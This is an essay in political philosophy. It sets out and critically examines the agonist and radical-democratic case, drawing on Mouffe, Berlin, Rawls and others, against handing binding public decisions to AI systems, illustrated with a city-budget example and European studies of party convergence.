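# Objections to agonism and radical democracy as critiques of AI rule

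## The agonist argument against government by AI

Agonism is the view that democracy should preserve conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to compete. The name comes from *agon*, the Greek word for a contest, and theorists also use it for the kind of conflict they favour. Its best-known defender is Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist who began developing the view in the 1980s with the Argentine philosopher Ernesto Laclau. Agonism is a form of radical democracy, a family of theories which hold that every democratic order is contingent (it could have turned out otherwise) and that people must be able to challenge it.

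Mouffe criticized the centrist politics of the 1990s and the philosophers who also put their faith in consensus. Over the past ten years, other writers have applied agonist ideas to algorithms, and lately to the prospect of AI systems that govern. Citizens disagree about ends, that is, about what is worth having and who should have it. These writers object to bias, error and secrecy, but their main complaint is that government by AI treats this disagreement as a problem with a correct answer.

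### From advice to rule

Public bodies give AI very different roles in their decisions. Sometimes a politician only asks it for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He could ignore the answers, and Swedish voters could still hold him to account for his decisions.

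AI mediation, in which AI helps people find common ground but people still make the decision, reaches further into politics. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county ran a month-long online consultation about the area's future. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas or voted on other people's. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted the results and identified points on which people with different views agreed. Local officials could work from the resulting summary but didn't have to follow it. Experimental systems such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also draft statements that a divided group might endorse.

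Albania's government announced in 2025 that an AI avatar would select the winners of all public supply contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. It aimed to end corruption by taking discretion away from officials. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the law professor Michael Livermore thinks the plan may be defensible, given how corrupt Albanian procurement has been, but he denies that procurement is purely technical. A system built to stamp out favouritism may not be able to distinguish an official who corruptly steers a contract to a cousin from one who steers contracts towards a newly arrived community as part of bringing it into political life.

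The agonist argument is directed against AI rule, an arrangement in which AI systems make binding public decisions or effectively settle them while humans keep formal authority. The definition includes the second case because human sign-off is weak evidence of human control. Livermore imagines a legion of isolated workers in cubicles clicking "approve", and he counts their control as merely formal. The definition also covers an AI adviser that nobody dares to contradict.

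Suppose that a city council quarrels every autumn over next year's budget. Tenants by the river want to keep their youth club open, homeowners on the hill want better roads, and shopkeepers want lower local taxes. An advisory system would forecast what each plan costs and leave the decision to the councillors. A mediating system would gather comments from the three groups and draft a compromise, which they could refuse. Under AI rule, the council passes a law that hands the budget over to the system. Each year the system uses surveys, service records and forecasts to calculate the spending plan that scores highest on a measure of residents' welfare, and the plan takes effect in January without a vote. Agonists object to this arrangement even if the system takes no bribes, forecasts better than the city treasurer did, and most residents say they are satisfied.

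### How Mouffe gets from conflict to adversaries

Mouffe distinguishes politics from "the political". Politics is the attempt to establish order through parties, laws and institutions. The political is the possibility of antagonism, a conflict between enemies who deny each other's legitimacy. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, holds that this possibility is present in all human relations, so politics can try to tame antagonism but cannot remove the possibility of it.

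Mouffe's reason lies in how groups form. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, a later restatement, she argues that there can be an "us" only where there is a "them". Most such differences are harmless most of the time, but any of them, whether religious, ethnic or economic, can turn into enmity once people come to see the other group as a threat to their identity or existence. Eliminating that possibility would require eliminating collective identities. She also argues, in *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, that properly political conflicts are antagonistic, though not all conflicts are, because they call for a choice between alternatives that reason alone cannot decide.

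If political disputes are not settled by reason, power must play some part in settling them. Mouffe describes that part using hegemony, a term that she and Laclau used for a social order that rests on power and excludes alternatives, though it may look natural or neutral. People establish such an order through particular acts at a particular time. Later the acts settle like sediment, and the next generation takes the result for common sense. The recurring example in *The Democratic Paradox* (Mouffe 2000) is the free-market settlement of the 1980s and 1990s. She argues that centre-left leaders such as Tony Blair accepted their opponents' terms and then described them as the unavoidable consequence of globalization. This is a case of depoliticization, which means presenting a contestable choice as a technical matter, so that it drops out of political dispute.

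Mouffe also opposes deliberative democracy, chiefly as developed by John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, which holds that decisions are legitimate when they could be justified in free reasoning among equals. Habermas and his followers accept that actual debate falls short of this ideal, but they attribute this to practical limits, since people never fully set aside their particular interests. Mouffe argues instead that the particular forms of life that seem to obstruct perfect reasoning are also what allow people to understand one another, so removing them would make conversation impossible. Any actual deliberation also has to stop somewhere, and stopping it is a decision that excludes other possibilities. She says that whoever makes that decision should take responsibility for it rather than attribute it to a general rule.

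Mouffe thinks democracies can avoid civil war, and that their task is to turn antagonism into agonism by changing how opponents regard each other. An adversary is an opponent whose views one fights but whose right to defend them one accepts. She distinguishes adversaries from what liberals call competitors, who want to win office but leave the existing order of power unchanged. Adversaries want to replace that order with a different one, and one side has to lose. A conflictual consensus keeps them from becoming enemies. They agree on liberty and equality for all and on the procedures under which they fight, but dispute what liberty and equality mean. A social democrat and a free-market liberal can both believe in equality and want opposite tax laws. They may compromise, but Mouffe calls compromises temporary respites. She considers accepting an adversary's view more a conversion than the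 result of rational persuasion, and likens it to the way scientists adopt a new paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's account. People who reject the conflictual consensus remain enemies, and her critics doubt that she can say where to draw the line between enemies and adversaries.

### The rest of the family

Other agonists and radical democrats reach similar conclusions from different starting points, and the case against AI rule borrows from several of them.

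William Connolly, an American theorist, cares more about citizens' attitudes than about conflict between parties. He told Wenman (2014), in *An Interview with William E. Connolly*, that a plural society faces recurrent tension between the diversity it already recognizes and new movements that challenge it. A few decades earlier, he noted, no liberal list of rights had included gay marriage or doctor-assisted suicide. He asks people to accept, without resentment, that their deepest convictions look contestable to others. Mouffe finds this too optimistic because she thinks antagonism can be tamed but never eliminated through ethics.

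In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (2016), the media scholar Kate Crawford draws attention to the work of the Canadian philosopher James Tully. Tully sees politics as a kind of game whose players can debate and amend the rules while they play. He connects human freedom to these contests, in which cultures seek recognition from one another.

The French philosopher Claude Lefort contrasted democracy with monarchy, in which power seemed to belong by nature to the king. In a democracy, he told Rosanvallon (2013) in *Trial by Politics*, power belongs to no one. Its place is empty, and those who occupy it must regularly open it to contest again. The people cannot fill the place as a single body either, because they are themselves "composite, multiple, and conflictual".

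In *Disagreement* (1995), Jacques Rancière uses "police" to mean the ordinary arrangement that assigns people their places and treats some speech as argument and other speech as noise. Politics, in his sense, is rarer and happens when people whom this arrangement does not count act as the equals of those it does.

### The argument in four premises

Aimed at AI rule, these ideas combine into an argument with four premises. None of the theorists lays it out in exactly this form.

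1. Conflict about ends cannot be eliminated.
2. Every settlement of such conflict excludes alternatives and so exercises power.
3. A settlement is acceptable only if legitimate opponents can keep contesting it.
4. AI rule presents settlements as correct answers and so closes them to contest.

Therefore AI rule is unacceptable.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 support premise 3. If people could one day agree about ends, or if some settlement left nobody out, it would be hard to see why contest had to go on forever.

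Premise 1 concerns ends, and it leaves a great deal for experts and machines to do. In the city, a good forecast can settle whether resurfacing the hill roads will save drivers four minutes a day, but not whether those four minutes matter more than a place for teenagers to go in the evening. The tenants and homeowners may know all the same facts and still disagree. This particular quarrel may stop if the youth club closes, the tenants move away or the homeowners change their minds, but according to the premise, some conflict about ends will always take its place. Agonists expect this because people keep making demands that nobody had anticipated, as Connolly's examples show.

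Premise 2 applies to the city when someone defines the welfare measure. That person must decide whether to count every resident equally or give extra weight to the poorest, how many years ahead to consider, and whether to include people who work in the city but live elsewhere. Some councillor could have defended each possible choice in a debate, and each produces a different budget. If the youth club closes under the chosen definition, the tenants have lost to someone, even if they cannot say to whom. Splitting the money equally among the three groups would not avoid this, because an equal split is itself a contestable idea of fairness and ignores anyone outside those groups. Rancière's question also arises here, since a person with no registered address may never receive the survey, and counting the replies more exactly would not include her.

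Under premise 3, agonists object to excluding alternatives only when the losers cannot carry on the fight. The old council excluded alternatives every year, but the tenants could tell the majority directly that it had chosen badly, put up candidates and win the money back the following year. They had to live with the closed club in the meantime, but their defeat was provisional. Mouffe describes every consensus as the temporary result of a provisional hegemony. Lefort's idea of power as an empty place is much the same, since the winners only ever hold power temporarily.

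Premise 3 requires that citizens be able to choose between what Mouffe calls real alternatives, not just file complaints. Some party or movement must therefore offer a different budget and have a chance of enacting it. On Tully's view of politics, citizens must also be able to contest the rules, which in the city are the welfare measure itself and the law that put the system in charge. The word "legitimate" limits who can appeal to premise 3, so a party that wanted to take the vote away from tenants could not do so.

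### How AI rule would close the contest

The first three premises would apply equally to a king or a central bank. Only premise 4 is about AI, and writers who apply agonism to algorithms mostly focus on it.

Crawford made the connection with Mouffe in 2016, writing about algorithms that ranked search results and recommended books. She argues that such algorithms pick the winners of contests over information out of users' sight. Amazon tells shoppers that certain books sell together, but not who bought them or whether the buyers hated them. Users see only a single result or a tidy selection, although the ranking embodies political choices about which knowledge counts as appropriate and legitimate.

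Her most telling case is the Reddit forum where thousands of people tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in April 2013. A theory that the culprit was a missing university student collected hundreds of votes and rose to the top. Within an hour news organizations were naming the student, who had nothing to do with the attack. The ranking made the theory look like a conclusion the forum had agreed on, but many people objected in the surviving posts, and some called the thread a witch hunt while it was still going on.

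Crawford does not conclude that algorithms must always work this way. She finds people contesting every ranking: publishers who game the bestseller lists, pranksters who rigged *Time* magazine's poll of influential people, engineers who disagree over the design. She proposes agonism as a design ideal. Platforms could copy Wikipedia, whose history and talk pages let readers see the disputes behind an article, including those over material that editors have since deleted.

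Later writers turned from ranking to governing and drew on Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people who live in fear of one another should submit to a single sovereign, whose judgment ends their disputes. König (2020), in *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan*, finds the same bargain in algorithmic governance, the use of algorithms to steer and coordinate what people do. He argues that the arrangement produces satisfying results only if people comply and give up contesting it, and in that sense it "eliminates the political". In his own summary of the paper, König allows that such a system may respond very well to individual preferences and accommodate a wide variety of them, but argues that it would still differ in kind from democratic politics. His objection therefore applies even to a system that works well, such as the well-run city budget with its satisfied residents.

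*Erasing Agonism* (*Philosophy & Social Criticism*, June 2026) takes the comparison further than König, arguing that algorithmic governance resembles Hobbes's scheme in some respects but suppresses contestation more than it does. *The ‘Algorithmic Leviathan’ in Global Space*, a conference paper scheduled for January 2027, extends König's side of the comparison to coordination across borders. It argues that when a system satisfies each person's preferences by optimization, the occasions for political contest disappear.

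Livermore's essay in The Regulatory Review suggests one way that government by AI could suppress contest more thoroughly than an absolute sovereign, though he argues from the American tradition of checks and balances and makes no use of Mouffe. A sovereign has to rule through other people. Officials argue with their superiors, delay and sometimes refuse, and judges block orders. Livermore regards this friction as a protection against tyranny and thinks liberal democracy depends on it. He warns that in an automated system there is "no one to persuade", and the only way to change how the state uses its power is to rewrite the algorithm. He expects the danger to grow as the systems improve, because each improvement makes it harder to refuse the next use.

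A mother from the city's riverside might ask why the youth club has shut. She gets a clear and courteous explanation that closing it raised the welfare score. If she can show that the system used the wrong attendance figures, it will recalculate, and the decision may change in her favour. But her real objection is that the score measures the wrong thing, and nobody owes her an answer to that, because nobody stood for election on the welfare measure or has to defend it in January. The councillors can truthfully say that they did not choose to close the club, which leaves no one to take responsibility for what the decision excludes, as Mouffe demands.

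Premise 4 could still hold if the council kept the legal power to repeal its law, because presenting the budget as the correct answer can close off opposition. Other citizens would then see someone who opposes the budget as mistaken or selfish, rather than as an adversary with a rival plan, as they would if the budget were presented as a majority's choice. They would have no reason to treat her view as a real alternative. On Mouffe's account, neoliberal economics became common sense in this way in the 1990s, although no law forbade anyone to oppose it.

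### The stability claim

Agonists often also predict that when people have no legitimate outlet for a conflict, it will return in more dangerous forms (the stability claim).

Mouffe offers a mechanism for this. People bring passions to politics and need collective identities to attach them to. Where parties offer clearly different programmes, the passions go into the contest between them. Where the parties agree, or where an order has come to seem natural, people lose interest in voting and look for an "us" elsewhere, in nation, religion, ethnicity or non-negotiable moral values. *The Democratic Paradox* argues that those who resist the dominant order then have no legitimate way to express their resistance, and that right-wing populists move into the space the left has abandoned, since they are often the only ones who still denounce the consensus. In the city, the tenants might give up on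 local elections for a few years and then flock to a candidate who tells them that the budget system is a weapon of the people on the hill.

The stability claim differs from the four premises because it is empirical and appeals to a different worry. Premise 3 is about what citizens owe one another. Someone who doesn't care about that and only wants a quiet city would still have a reason to fear AI rule if the stability claim were true. But if the residents lived calmly under the system for thirty years, that would be evidence against the stability claim, while an agonist could still insist that the tenants had been entitled to a fight.

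## Whether conflict about ends can be eliminated

Premise 1, that no one can eliminate conflict about ends, creates a problem for the conclusion it is meant to support. If the premise is true, AI rule can't eliminate such conflict either, and it is hard to see what agonists fear. When the council hands its budget to the system, the tenants and homeowners still disagree, as agonists would predict. But if AI rule could end such conflicts, premise 1 is false, and agonists lose their main reason for thinking that contest must go on forever.

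Agonists usually answer that AI rule would hide conflict without ending it. Whether this answer works depends on what kind of claim premise 1 is, and Mouffe's version is the hardest to classify.

### What could count against Mouffe's claim

Mouffe concedes in *The Democratic Paradox* that adversaries sometimes stop disagreeing, but she adds that this "does not prove that antagonism has been eradicated". The reply is fair as far as it goes, because she claims that antagonism is always possible, and it can remain possible even after a long absence.

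Mouffe could give the same reply whatever happened. If the tenants and homeowners quarrel, she can say the quarrel confirms her theory, and if they agree, she can call their agreement the temporary result of a hegemony. She also counts many things as displaced conflict, including religious and ethnic movements, the Clinton sex scandal, crusades against corruption and the habit of taking political questions to court. She may be partly right about each of these, but anyone prepared to find hidden conflict in a lawsuit, a scandal or a church will nearly always find some.

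This would probably not bother Mouffe, because she doesn't offer the claim as an empirical one. She calls the obstacles to a full consensus "ontological", meaning that they are part of what social life is and would remain if people knew more or had more time to talk. A test of the claim therefore has to examine her argument. We know that an unbroken window can break because we know what glass is like, and Mouffe similarly relies on an account of how groups form, in which every "us" requires a "them" and any "them" can come to look like a threat.

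Both parts are open to doubt. A group can define itself against its own past, as West Germany to some extent did after 1945, and then no living group has to serve as "them". Even where there is a "them", very little follows from the possibility of enmity. Rival chess clubs could become enemies under bad enough circumstances, but constitutions aren't designed to guard against that. Judging AI rule requires knowing how likely enmity is and what makes it more likely, not just that it is possible.

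### From inevitable to good

Even if conflict is inevitable, it doesn't follow that it is good. Disease and bookkeeping errors are inevitable too, but doctors and auditors still try to reduce them. Mouffe objects to this kind of inference when her opponents make it. When some centrists observed that left and right had blurred together and welcomed the change, she replied that the fact didn't justify the value judgment. The same rule applies to agonists. Wenman (2013), in a book-length account of agonistic democracy, lists pluralism, tragedy and the value of conflict as separate components of the view. It helps to keep them separate because a person can accept the first two and still consider conflict undesirable.

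The inevitability of conflict does support the narrower conclusion that we can only choose between ways of living with it, so the promise of removing conflict is a bad reason to adopt an institution. Mouffe mostly argues along these lines, holding that because antagonisms will not go away, it is preferable to give them a political outlet. But whether an outlet is preferable depends on what happens without one, so her argument depends on the stability claim.

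Agonists who don't want to rely on it can appeal instead to premise 3, which is based on what the losers are owed and doesn't require that conflict benefit anyone.

Premise 1 also doesn't imply that any particular conflict must last, or that the total amount of conflict is fixed. A mediator can settle the dispute about the youth club without refuting the premise. The premise leaves open which disagreements an AI may properly reduce, but it doesn't make every reduction suspect.

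### Four sources of disagreement

"Conflict about ends" covers several kinds of disagreement, and better information helps resolve some more than others. The quarrel over the youth club is partly about facts, because the homeowners believe that the club attracts trouble and the tenants believe that it prevents it. It is partly about interests, since the same money can't pay for both the club and the roads. It is also about values, because people disagree about whether the city owes more to those with least or should treat every taxpayer alike. For some riverside families it is about identity too, because their parents built the club and they would take its closure to mean that they don't count.

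John Rawls gave the standard account of why people disagree even when they argue in good faith. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he set aside prejudice, selfishness and ignorance and listed six "burdens of judgment":

- The evidence is complex and points in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations matter give them different weights.
- Concepts are vague, so hard cases call for interpretation.
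- The whole course of a person's life shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values.
- There are often different kinds of moral consideration on each side, and it is hard to combine them into one verdict.
- No set of institutions has room for every value, so a society has to select.

Better information mainly lightens the burden of complex evidence. A system that accurately forecast crime around the club could end the argument about trouble, provided both sides trusted it. It might also help with vagueness, by pointing out that the two sides mean different things by "fair". Better information helps much less with the other burdens. A homeowner who reads how riverside teenagers spend their evenings may come to weigh the competing considerations differently, but her neighbour can believe the same account and still weigh them as before.

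Rawls left interests off his list because he wanted to explain disagreement that doesn't come from self-seeking. When interests conflict, the parties have sometimes overlooked a deal, such as opening the school gym to teenagers after six, and a good system would find it. But when the money really is short, information can sharpen the conflict, because a homeowner who learns exactly what the club costs him each year knows how much he stands to gain by opposing it.

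The classic argument about values is Isaiah Berlin's. Near the start of his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he observed that where people agree on ends, only technical questions remain, and "experts or machines" could settle those. He didn't expect people to agree on ends. According to his value pluralism, there are many genuine values, they conflict, and no common scale ranks them for every case. Berlin thought that the values on both sides are real and that whoever gives one up loses something, which distinguishes his view from relativism. Clemens, in *Wertepluralismus ohne Relativismus* ("value pluralism without relativism"), illustrates the problem with Antigone, who must either obey the king's law or bury her brother. If Berlin is right, a city with a perfect forecast of what each budget sacrifices would still have to choose which sacrifice to make.

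Mouffe has most to add about identities. She denies that politics simply represents groups that already exist, because political practice helps to form them. People who rent by the river may have thought of themselves as "the tenants" only once the budget fight began. A system that takes residents' preferences from surveys, however accurate, treats as fixed something that a campaign could change, and if there are no more campaigns, some groups may never form.

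### Does the case need Mouffe's ontology?

Berlin and Mouffe both conclude that conflict will last, but they mean different kinds of conflict. For Berlin the conflict is between values and can take place inside one person, as it does in Antigone. It ends in loss but doesn't have to make people enemies. For Mouffe the conflict is between groups and can always turn into enmity.

Berlin's argument is weakened by its reliance on value pluralism, a disputed thesis in ethics. A utilitarian who thinks that every value can be reduced to welfare will reject it, and the people who designed the city's welfare measure may well be utilitarians. But to refute Berlin, such a critic would have to produce the common scale and show why someone who understood it would be unreasonable to reject it. It is not similarly clear what a critic of Mouffe's claim would have to show.

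Value pluralism also doesn't guarantee disagreement, because everyone in the city might rank the competing values the same way. But Rawls argued that people who live freely come to rank values differently because they lead different lives. He thought that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society loyal to a single religious, philosophical or moral doctrine. He still hoped for agreement on basic principles of justice, but Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice as reasonably as they do about religion. The city's dispute over whether to give extra weight to its poorest residents seems to support Waldron's objection.

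Another argument starts from political practice and needs no theory of value. Westphal, in *Agonaler Pluralismus, Populismus und die Konturen einer realistischen Demokratietheorie*, reconstructs the view of political realists, who think theory should start from how politics works and not from moral ideals. One of them, Matt Sleat, argues that politics exists because people have to live alongside others they disagree with, and that it handles these disagreements but rarely settles them. Every political order also ranks some values above others and coerces people who reject the ranking. That is close to premises 1 and 2. Westphal thinks Mouffe's theory shares much with realism but, at least until her later work on populism, engaged too little with the actual contexts of democratic politics.

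The case against AI rule can do without Mouffe's ontology and rest on the weaker premise that nobody can eliminate conflict about ends while people remain free. This premise also answers half the dilemma. A government might well eliminate such conflict by controlling what people read until nobody could imagine a different budget, though those people would not be free. If an AI system could do the same more easily, that would be a reason to fear it and wouldn't contradict the premise.

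Agonists who adopt the weaker premise must admit that particular conflicts can fade, and that lasting disagreement may never turn into enmity. They also still need premises 2 and 3. *The problem of value pluralism* (2021), a review of George Crowder's book on Berlin, notes that Crowder finds pluralism relevant to toleration and distributive justice as well as to agonistic politics, so accepting pluralism does not by itself make someone an agonist.

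### Innerarity's argument that AI cannot take over

The Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) reaches a more reassuring conclusion in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*. He argues that AI is by nature unsuited to political decisions, however far the technology advances. Political problems are ambiguous, and people dispute what the problem even is. Politics is also contingent, in that a decision is political when it still isn't clear what to do after the experts and analysts have done their work. Algorithms, he says, need defined problems and work through "if… then" rules and binary categories, and they lose the context on which human judgment depends. By "impossible" he means that handing politics over to an AI would be a bad substitution, with worse decisions on the central questions, not that nobody could do it.

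The claim about ambiguity is out of date. Current language models use context to work out what a person making a vague request probably meant, and they can argue several sides of an ill-defined question. They make mistakes, but they don't work like decision trees. If the case against AI rule depended on machines handling ambiguity badly, it would weaken with each new model.

Innerarity makes a better argument in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (2024). Algorithms pursue goals that someone has given them, whereas democratic politics is largely about what the goals should be. His example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. It could satisfy as many families' preferences as possible, or it could aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both, and people can disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. In his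 view, the idea that pursuing a goal efficiently makes debate about the goal unnecessary is an ideology of optimization and a strategy of depoliticization.

The claim that "algorithms can't set ends" is false if it is about ability, since a current model will recommend a goal for New York's schools and give reasons, but it is more plausible as a claim about authority. If Berlin is right that no common scale ranks the two goals, the model's recommendation is one defensible ranking among several. Somebody still has to adopt it, and doing so is a political decision even if they don't call it one.

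Innerarity's account of legitimacy supports the same conclusion, though he gives two justifications for democracy and has to choose between them. In the earlier article he describes democratic practices as ways of guarding against error. If that were the main case for democracy, an AI that made fewer errors would have a claim to rule. But both works ultimately rest legitimacy on authorization, and the later one calls the ultimate argument for democracy "decisional" rather than epistemic: citizens have the right to decide, whether they use it well or badly. That argument holds however much AI improves. But it also changes the claim about AI from "cannot" to "has no right to", so it offers no assurance that AI rule won't happen.

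### Hidden conflict

The other half of the dilemma is why anyone should worry about AI rule if it can't end conflict among free people. Agonists answer that a government can take away the means of carrying on a conflict without ending the conflict. The tenants can lose both the club and their say over the budget even if the system changes no one's mind.

This answer becomes as untestable as Mouffe's original claim if it counts every silence as "hidden conflict". Tenants who stop complaining may have given up, or they may have come to like the roads. The two cases differ in how the tenants would behave if the question reopened. If a party with a real chance of winning promised to restore the club and the tenants rushed to support it, the conflict had been there all along. If they showed little interest, it had probably gone. Turnout, lawsuits and private conversations give weaker clues in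 the meantime.

The stability claim needs such tests, because it predicts that hidden conflict will come back, and in worse forms.

### Do converging parties feed radical ones?

Nobody has observed a city or country under AI rule for long enough to test that prediction. The closest large body of evidence concerns Mouffe's original case, the convergence of the main parties of left and right. If she is right, radical parties should gain support when this happens.

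An early test went against Mouffe's account, on which extreme-right voting should fall as the main left and right parties move further apart. Arzheimer and Carter (2006), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Right-Wing Extremist Party Success*, pooled surveys of 50,276 voters from 24 elections in seven West European countries between 1984 and 2001. They used party manifestos to measure the distance between the main parties on matters such as multiculturalism and law and order. In their model, extreme-right voting rose slightly as the distance grew, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). The causation may also run backwards, because mainstream parties sometimes move apart to fight off the extreme right.

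The same model contains a result that fits Mouffe's argument better. The odds of an extreme-right vote were roughly twice as high where a grand coalition of the main parties had governed before the election. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. But a grand coalition is closer than similar manifestos are to the situation that worries agonists, because parties that normally oppose each other govern together.

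Spoon and Klüver (2019), in *Party convergence and vote switching*, analysed nearly 15,000 individual vote choices in 30 elections across 16 West and East European countries between 2001 and 2013. They found that as mainstream parties converged on the left-right scale, their supporters became more likely to switch to a party outside the mainstream. This supports the idea that voters look for alternatives when the mainstream parties stop offering them a choice. It is less clear that the alternatives they find are dangerous. In their summary, *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?* (2019), they report that 36% of all those who switched went to communist parties and 26% to greens, against 13% to nationalists. A vote for the greens looks more like agonism working as Mouffe would wish than like repressed conflict returning in a dangerous form.

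Counting only the voters who leave mainstream parties can also mislead, because others may be coming back. In *Comparative vote switching*, Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi therefore estimated the flows in both directions, using 156 elections in 18 West European countries. Their scale of convergence runs from about −4 (far apart) to 0 (identical). Each one-unit step towards convergence was associated with an extra 0.86 percentage points of the electorate moving from mainstream parties to radical-right, radical-left or green challengers, with a credible interval of 0.19 to 1.55. It was also associated with about 0.29 extra points moving the other way, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. They put the probability that convergence worsens the mainstream's net balance at 87.5%, which they treat as only limited support.

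The average combines different results for the left and right. Convergence did predict net losses from the mainstream right to the radical right, but on the left it produced more voter movement in both directions and no systematic net loss. This partly fits Mouffe's account, since the radical right gains, but she expected those gains to come from workers whom social democrats had abandoned. The point isn't settled, because Grant and Tilley (2022), in *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence*, emphasize voters' sense that the main parties have become alike and conclude that the left suffers more.

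The studies make a modest version of the stability claim plausible. When the main parties offer less choice, more voters leave them, and some go to the radical right. The effects are a percentage point or two, well short of the explosion of antagonisms Mouffe warns of. The studies measure only votes. Whether such votes lead to hatred or violence depends on how conflicts escalate, which none of the studies examined.

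Applying these results to AI rule is even harder. A voter who dislikes converging parties can blame their leaders, but a tenant who dislikes the budget may not know whom to blame, which could make her either angrier or more resigned. If the system forecasts well and the streets improve, satisfaction might offset some of the frustration, as it might not under a tired grand coalition. Most importantly, every voter in these studies could still vote for a challenger. So can the tenants, as long as the city elects a council that could repeal the budget law. If no election could take back the system's authority, people would lose the outlet these researchers measured, and we can't infer from European voting records what they would do then.

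## Who counts as a legitimate adversary

Premise 3 protects only legitimate opponents, so anyone who uses it against AI rule must be able to say which opponents are legitimate and why. If agonists can't do that, the council can answer any objection to its budget system by declaring the objectors illegitimate.

Deliberative democrats have criticized Mouffe most sharply on who counts as a legitimate adversary. Eva Erman and Andrew Knops argue that her account of adversaries depends on the shared reasoning she claims to do without. John Dryzek worries, more practically, that the contests she recommends would turn adversaries back into enemies.

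### Three deliberative arguments

Erman (2009), in *What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?*, argues that conflict presupposes shared understanding. Two groups can want different things without being in conflict. They come into conflict once each takes the other to be making a claim that competes with its own, which requires some common grasp of what the dispute is about. They also have to treat each other as people who can make claims and answer for them. People acquire all this by communicating, so communication comes before conflict, whereas Mouffe puts conflict first. Erman's view owes a good deal to Habermas. In *Conflict and Universal Moral Theory*, she argues that discourse ethics, his theory of moral argument, offers a more correct understanding of conflict than liberal theories of impartiality do.

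Erman's argument fits the budget dispute, but some conflicts require very little shared understanding. Two villages without a common language can fight over a well as long as each understands that the other is taking the water. Even the tenants and homeowners may share only the knowledge that nobody can spend the same money twice, which gives them no reason to expect agreement. Still, Erman exposes a gap in Mouffe's account. Mouffe assumes that enemies who become adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, but she doesn't explain how that commitment arises. August (2024), in *Understanding democratic conflicts*, suggests that sociology could help fill this gap, because people who fight repeatedly often come to accept common rules.

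Knops accuses Mouffe of contradicting herself. He first made the charge in *Agonism as Deliberation* (2007), and Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, defends it against two critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Mouffe asserts that a rational consensus including everyone is impossible, even in principle.
2. She means this to hold everywhere, and she offers reasons for it.
3. Anyone who offers everyone reasons for a claim treats it as possible that everyone will agree for those reasons.
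4. So what she does in making the assertion contradicts what she asserts.

Philosophers call this a performative contradiction. Knops adds that Mouffe relies on agreement elsewhere too. The adversaries in her theory have to agree on liberty and equality, and when she calls for fighting oppression, she assumes that people can recognize it.

Mouffe can answer the main charge, that she contradicts herself by arguing rationally that reason can't settle political conflicts. Mathematicians have proved that no proof from the usual axioms can settle certain questions, and they didn't contradict themselves by proving it. Mouffe's argument can be consistent in the same way, as long as her claim isn't itself a move in a political conflict. But she and Laclau tend to treat every claim about society as political, and if that includes this one, she can't use this defense.

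Fuat Gürsözlü, one of the critics Knops answers, defends Mouffe by accepting that her agonism is another hegemonic project. He says she may speak of shared values within that project, because a consensus on them would establish a hegemony, and she doesn't claim it would eliminate hegemony. This defense is coherent, but it gives people outside the project no reason to join. Boomsma (2018), in *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism*, sides with Mouffe against Erman, Dryzek and Knops but still concludes that accepting her basic distinctions is a matter of conviction.

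Knops's further argument in reply to Gürsözlü is weaker. He says that if Mouffe allows partial agreements, she must allow that some are less partial than others, and so that a least partial agreement, one that takes in everybody's interests, is conceivable. This doesn't follow. A budget that satisfies nine residents in ten is less partial than one that satisfies six, but there may be no budget that satisfies everyone.

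Knops is more persuasive about what it takes to identify a hegemony. Suppose a tenant says that the city's welfare measure reflects the outlook of people on the hill but is passed off as reflecting everyone's. To show this, she has to describe what the measure leaves out and relate it to what the measure includes, in terms that people on the hill can follow. Knops points out that she is then building a wider understanding, as deliberative democrats want people to do. He would keep agonism as an account of one stage, when differences come to light, in a longer process of reaching agreements that are less partial.

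His account of that process has an odd consequence for AI rule, however. He describes understanding as prediction. One person says something, expects a certain response, and revises her picture of the other when the response surprises her. An AI system with years of survey data might predict the residents' responses better than their neighbours could. If prediction were enough, the system could understand the whole city without anyone persuading anyone else. Knops does require the prediction to be mutual, so residents would also have to be able to predict the system's responses. But a deliberative democrat who objects to AI rule probably also needs to insist that the people concerned do the arguing themselves.

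Dryzek (2005), in *Deliberative Democracy in Divided Societies*, considers societies where one group's identity involves denying another's, as when two peoples claim the same territory. Mouffe wants such groups to bring their passions into public contest and also to stop seeing each other as enemies, which requires their identities to be open to change. Dryzek thinks a heated contest over identity is more likely to harden identities than to loosen them, because people under attack have reason to unite against their opponents. He also objects that contest alone produces no binding decisions, and that Mouffe doesn't explain where those would come from. He proposes separating contest from decision-making, with groups sharing power in the state while citizens argue in a public sphere at some distance from it.

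The first objection depends on how people behave, so conceptual argument can't settle it. The second seems overstated. Mouffe accepts elections and parliaments, and a majority vote produces a binding decision without requiring agreement on the merits. But the losers comply because they accept the procedure, so Mouffe still has to distinguish people who accept it from people who don't.

### Where agonism ends

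Mouffe's test is whether each side accepts the other's right to defend its views, and it is hard to apply to any of the following actions. Suppose some tenants hand out leaflets calling the homeowners parasites, which is hateful but takes away nobody's rights. Other tenants break the law for an afternoon by sitting down in front of the resurfacing machines. A homeowners' group then files a lawsuit that follows the law but would strip opponents of their vote by removing short-term renters from the electoral roll.

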